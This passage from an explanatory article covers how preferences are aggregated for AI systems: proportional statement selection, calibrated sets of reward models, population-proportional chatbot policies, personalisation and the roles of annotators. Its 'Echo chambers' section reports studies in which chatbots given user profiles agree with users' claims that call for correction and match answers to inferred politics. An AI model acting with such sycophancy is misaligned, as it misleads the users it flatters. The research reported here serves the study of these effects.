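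Requiring one represented member out of 20 protects more people than it seems to, because the rule applies to every possible group of 20. Suppose 49 people share an approved statement. If the list left 20 of them unrepresented, those 20 would be a large enough group with no represented member, which the rule forbids. At most 19 of the 49 can therefore be left out.

The rule doesn't require sorting people into groups beforehand. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that a platform therefore needs no demographic labels, and that the groups the rule protects can change between topics. A minority spread over several clusters has the same protection as one that forms its own cluster, as long as its members approve of something in common.

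The threshold still excludes small minorities. A group of 5 per cent reaches it only if the list has at least 20 statements. In the health service consultation, with 1,000 patients and ten adopted statements, the threshold is 100 patients, so the list satisfies justified representation even though it leaves out all 50 deaf patients.

The rule also gives people a place on the list but no veto, whereas an opinion group has a veto under group-aware consensus. A longer list might have to include something the deaf patients want, but it could still keep all ten phone statements.

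Some rules raise the threshold to make strategic voting less rewarding. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) defines weaker guarantees, under which a group whose members all approve of the same item and no other must be d times as large to be sure of getting it. With d = 2, the group of 20 in the example would need 40 members.

### Balancing the places

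A simple algorithm can meet the basic guarantee. It repeatedly adds the statement that the most unrepresented people approve of, stopping when no statement has the approval of at least n/k of them. It then fills the remaining places using any score the designer likes, such as total approvals.

In the 51-to-49 consultation, this algorithm first adds a statement from the larger side and then one from the smaller. If it fills the other three places by total approvals, all three go to the larger side. The list satisfies justified representation, but 49 per cent of the people get only one of the five places.

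Balanced justified representation prevents this. It requires a way to assign each person to one selected statement, with people divided as evenly as possible among the statements. Any group of n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of the statement assigned to them. In the example, each statement gets 20 people. If the smaller side had only one statement, 29 of its 49 members would be assigned to statements they reject, which is more than the threshold of 20. Each side must therefore have two or three of the five places.

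Hafid and colleagues word the condition more strictly, requiring that someone in the group be assigned to the shared statement itself. No list could always meet that version, since five places couldn't hold six unanimously approved statements. Their experiments used an approximate method that avoids the problem by filling one place at a time and setting aside n/k of the chosen statement's supporters before filling the next.

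### What proportional lists cost

Reserving places for minorities can displace statements that score better on another measure. Revel and colleagues prove that if statements are scored by their approval rate in the least supportive group, a list of k statements that satisfies justified representation may, in the worst case, have only 1/k of the best possible total score, or an eighth for a list of eight.

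The guarantee reduces the total score much less when people fall into a few groups that each share an approved statement. Statements for two such groups take up at most two of the eight places, so the designer can give the other six to the highest-scoring statements. The best possible total without the guarantee is then at most 8/6, or about 1.33, times the total with it.

Revel and colleagues tested this on ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. The comments came from two sessions, each with about 300 participants, on Remesh, a platform where people answer in their own words and vote on some of each other's comments. The researchers selected eight comments per question using three scores, with and without the guarantee. The table shows the average share of participants who approved of none of the eight.

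| Score used to choose comments | Unrepresented without the guarantee | Unrepresented with it | Loss of score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Text classifier for qualities such as respect and reasoning | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

One or two comments were enough to satisfy the guarantee on every question, which is why meeting it required giving up little. The guarantee therefore did not determine the other six or seven places. With about 300 people and eight places, a group needed about 38 members, or 12.5 per cent, to have a claim to a place.

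The second score is a form of bridging, and its lists satisfied justified representation on only half the questions. A comment that the left, centre and right all accept may not represent people in each camp who hold stronger views. The text classifier's lists satisfied justified representation on every question, although the classifier doesn't use votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that Remesh's estimates of missing votes may predict more agreement with longer comments, which the classifier also scores higher.

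### No rule wins on everything

Hafid and colleagues compared more rules on six questions from the same Remesh data. On the two questions where random selection did worst, the proportional rules reduced the unrepresented share fastest when the list was very short. Choosing the most approved statements did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse, probably because popular statements tend to have the same supporters.

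Bridging consistently left fewer people unrepresented than choosing the most approved statements did, but usually more than the proportional rules did. It scored highest on consensus, defined as the highest approval rate any selected statement received in its least supportive political group. Bridging chooses statements by that same rate, so it was bound to score highest. Similarly, a rule designed to cover the full range of opinions usually covered that range best. On lists of moderate length, that rule sometimes left fewer people unrepresented than the proportional rules did.

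The researchers' own method combines balanced justified representation with a preference for varied statements. They judge it the best compromise for lists of up to about five statements. However, it defines similarity very broadly. Two statements count as near-duplicates unless more than 80 per cent of people vote differently on them, so two unrelated statements with 50 per cent approval each would usually be treated as near-duplicates.

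Both studies used the same Remesh data, so they don't independently confirm each other. The proportional rules also did well on Hafid and colleagues' second dataset, from 174 five-person discussion groups in Britain. The researchers couldn't test bridging on it because the public data didn't record participants' politics. The evidence that bridging does worse than proportional rules therefore comes from one American platform and one topic.

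The choice also depends on what the list is for. If officials will read it to learn what the public thinks, leaving out a fifth of participants is a serious fault. If two hostile groups need one statement they can both sign, consensus matters more than representing every participant.

### Several reward models that match the split

For training a chatbot, the counterpart of a proportional list is a set of reward models whose rankings differ as much as people's do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight. For every pair of responses, the models that score the first higher should have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it.

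Suppose three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the models can match that split if the first and third prefer A and the second prefers B. If 50 per cent of annotators prefer C to D, the models can match that split if the first prefers C and the other two prefer D. The researchers measure error as the average squared gap between the models' split and the annotators', so a gap of ten percentage points on every pair gives an error of 0.01.

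A fairly small set of models can be accurate. If we draw K annotators at random and build a perfect reward model of each, we can use the models to estimate the share p of all annotators who prefer the first response in a pair. The expected squared error of this estimate is p(1 − p)/K, which is at most 1/(4K). Some set of 25 models must therefore have a mean squared error of 0.01 or less, however many annotators there are.

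That standard can still leave out a small minority. If 5 per cent of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair, ignoring them completely creates a gap of five points and an error of only 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues also show how to keep extreme views out of the set by removing models that disagree unusually often with the population. This could also remove a model of a small minority whose view is rare but not dangerous.

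Finding a perfectly matched set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one step by step. They train one reward model on the annotators' splits and the next on the errors that remain. After adding each model, they adjust all the weights.

The tests used four datasets with averages of 3.5 to 10 annotators per pair, although in one dataset the annotators were other AI models. With two to four reward models, the error was already lower than any single model could achieve by always siding with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models.

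Like a set of reward models, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70-to-30 split. But a chatbot trained on that one model's scores will still favor whichever response scores higher. With several reward models, the developer can train several chatbots that favor different responses.

The method needs no annotator identifiers, but without them the data can't show which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose half of annotators prefer short answers to long ones, and half prefer formal answers to casual ones. Two reward models, one favouring short, formal answers and the other long, casual ones, would match both splits. So would one favouring short, casual answers and another favouring long, formal ones. A user who wants short, formal answers may therefore find that neither resulting chatbot suits them.

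The developer must then decide which chatbot answers. The developer could pick one at random, in proportion to the chatbots' weights, which preserves variety across many conversations but may fail the person asking. If the chatbots that warn people with kidney disease about ibuprofen hold 5 per cent of the weight, these users would see the warning one time in 20.

### One chatbot that divides its answers

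In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar aim with a single policy. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent another, a chatbot trained using RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model always gives the first. With their method, population-proportional alignment, the chatbot would give the first about 51 per cent of the time and the second about 49 per cent.

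With more than two responses, pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on how many people like each one best. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the number who rank it first can't exceed the number who prefer it to its strongest rival. The method gives each response a probability equal to this limit, u, divided by the sum of the limits for all responses.

For example, suppose 55 people rank three responses A, B, C; 25 rank them B, A, C; and 20 rank them C, B, A.

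| Response | People who rank it first | Upper limit u | Probability of giving it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 55% | 0.55 | 45.8% |
| B | 25% | 0.45 | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 16.7% |

RLHF would always give A, but this method gives the 20 people who favour C their choice one time in six. The limits add up to 1.20, so the method guarantees every response at least 1/1.20, or 83 per cent, of its proportional share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

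The guarantee weakens when many responses are serious contenders. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share, which is a fifth when there are ten responses. They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group of 20 per cent can't raise its favourite's probability above 60 per cent, and the limit is often lower.

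The majority gets its favourite less often under this method. No method can answer proportionally and also always choose a response that beats every rival by majority vote. This one therefore includes a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional answers towards the majority's choice.

The experiments tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table compares the method's most proportional setting with standard training, which was RLHF for the films and DPO for the language model. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's choice to a random film, or, for the language model, to the original model's answer. The lowest share is the fraction of its fair share that the worst-treated option received, where 1 means it received its full fair share.

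| Task | Win rate, standard | Win rate, proportional | Lowest share, standard | Lowest share, proportional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Films | 77.8% | 59.9% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | 85.7% | 61.6% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Expertise of answers | 77.0% | 76.1% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Style of answers | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

For films, win rates fell by 18 points and every film got at least about half its fair share. The loss was larger for colours, and at least one colour still got less than a tenth of its fair share. The two realistic chatbot tasks showed little loss, but also little gain on expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for both chatbot tasks and classified the answers, which made the measurements less precise.

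The guarantee covers only first choices. It does not reserve any share of the answers for a compromise that everyone ranks second, even if that compromise would disappoint the fewest people.

### A separate model for each user

Personalisation lets a chatbot adapt its answers to each user, so one can get technical detail while another gets a simple analogy. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this can serve people with minority preferences much better without making the majority worse off.

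That argument assumes the developer can learn what each person wants, but personalised reward models may have only tens of labelled comparisons per user, according to *PerSPL* (2026). Developers cope by giving a shared model information about the user, by adding a few adjustable numbers for each user, or by training a model to adapt quickly to new people. *PerSPL* also uses responses the user never compared, and estimates how the user would have judged them.

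Gârbacea replies that a few examples can be enough, and that one graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal adjustments to a shared model. The second point addresses the concern about computing costs but not the shortage of data. A method that fills gaps with other people's preferences, like SharedRep-RLHF, will probably be least accurate for people who resemble few others.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and the best method that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6 per cent. When users strongly disagreed, the choice of method changed performance by as much as 36 per cent.

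The datasets had only five to eight users each, and two of the three were synthetic. The real one contained judgements of Reddit summaries by the five annotators who had supplied the most data, so it is weak evidence about users with only tens of comparisons. The majority label matched each of these annotators 81 to 87 per cent of the time, which left little for personalisation to improve. In one synthetic dataset the range was 33 to 93 per cent, so for the user at 33 per cent the majority label was less accurate than chance.

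Personalisation also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent. If a personalised reward model becomes worse at recognising dangerous answers, its user may get a chatbot with a better style that is less safe. Gârbacea's claim that nobody has to lose therefore depends on protecting these general abilities during training.

### Echo chambers

A chatbot that learns a user's opinions may agree with them when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. A response failed if it endorsed a claim that called for correction or qualification. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points.

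Earlier user conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different user, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. So some of the effect comes from the presence of personal material rather than from knowledge of this particular user.

Earlier studies had similar results, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with the user more when given a stored user profile, but Llama 4 Scout did not, and user context didn't increase agreement in GPT 5.1. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT matched its answers to the account owner's inferred political views, even when not told to.

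These studies measured what chatbots wrote, not whether users' opinions narrowed over time. Pooling may also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites research in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70 per cent after heavy use of language models. A personalised chatbot could adapt its tone and level of detail while still presenting opposing views, but the developer would have to train and test for that.

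### Decisions that everyone shares

Some decisions have to be the same for every user. A health service has one set of opening hours, and Community Notes either attaches a note to a post or doesn't. If a post contains a coded threat, hiding it only from the people it threatens leaves it visible to anyone who might act on it.

Gârbacea would let developers personalise style, tone, length and technical level freely, but value-laden topics only with safeguards. Gârbacea would keep accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others the same for everyone. But people disagree about what is harmful, so the developer still needs an aggregation rule for these shared limits. Gârbacea proposes setting them through open deliberation that people can challenge, which again raises the problem of whose objections count.

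Tailoring a warning to individual users can be hard even when the risk varies by user. A chatbot could show the ibuprofen warning only to users with kidney disease, but it would need a way to identify them. Some wouldn't want to disclose the disease, and others don't know they have it. Showing everyone the warning also protects users who have disclosed nothing.

### What are the annotators there to do?

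None of these methods can settle how much weight a minority's views should get, because that depends on why the developer consulted people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designer's judgement to new cases, supplying evidence, and having the authority to decide. Evidence can be about facts or about a community's opinions, and the two call for treating minorities differently.

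| Annotators' role | What dissent means | What a minority is owed | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designer's judgement | The annotator has probably misread what the designer wants | No special weight | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Supply evidence about facts | Someone may know something that others don't | A hearing for people placed to notice what others miss | Is this medication dose correct? |
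| Supply evidence about a community's views | Part of what the designer is trying to measure | A share that matches its size | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
| Hold authority | A disagreement to settle fairly | A fair procedure, and perhaps extra influence for very small groups | Should the chatbot take a stance on a disputed election? |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project openly used annotators to copy its researchers' judgement. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. That filter makes sense for this goal, but it would defeat the purpose if the annotators were supposed to represent the public.

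Coyne thinks minority preferences disappear partly because developers treat annotators inconsistently. A developer may recruit a representative sample of annotators but then remove outliers and treat the remaining disagreement as noise, as if the annotators were meant to reproduce the designer's judgments and sometimes failed.

Authority doesn't always require proportional results. Coyne notes that majority rule is a common, fair way to settle disagreements, particularly when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. The deaf patients have a stronger complaint than people who lose once, because the same 50 people lose all ten votes about phone calls.

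The roles also suit different methods. Pairwise calibration fits a developer who wants to reproduce the spread of opinion in a community. Justified representation fits a consultation whose participants have a right to be heard. Neither suits a question of fact. If three doctors in 100 know that a dose is dangerous, the chatbot shouldn't recommend it 97 per cent of the time.

Deciding which role applies can settle a dispute before anyone votes. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so if only a group of 5 per cent considers a phrase offensive, the community mostly finds it acceptable. But if members of the group say that people use the phrase to organise attacks on them, they are giving evidence about a fact, and their small number is no reason to discount it. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgement. A developer could ask a representative sample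 whether the phrase is offensive, and ask people who know how it is used whether it is a threat.
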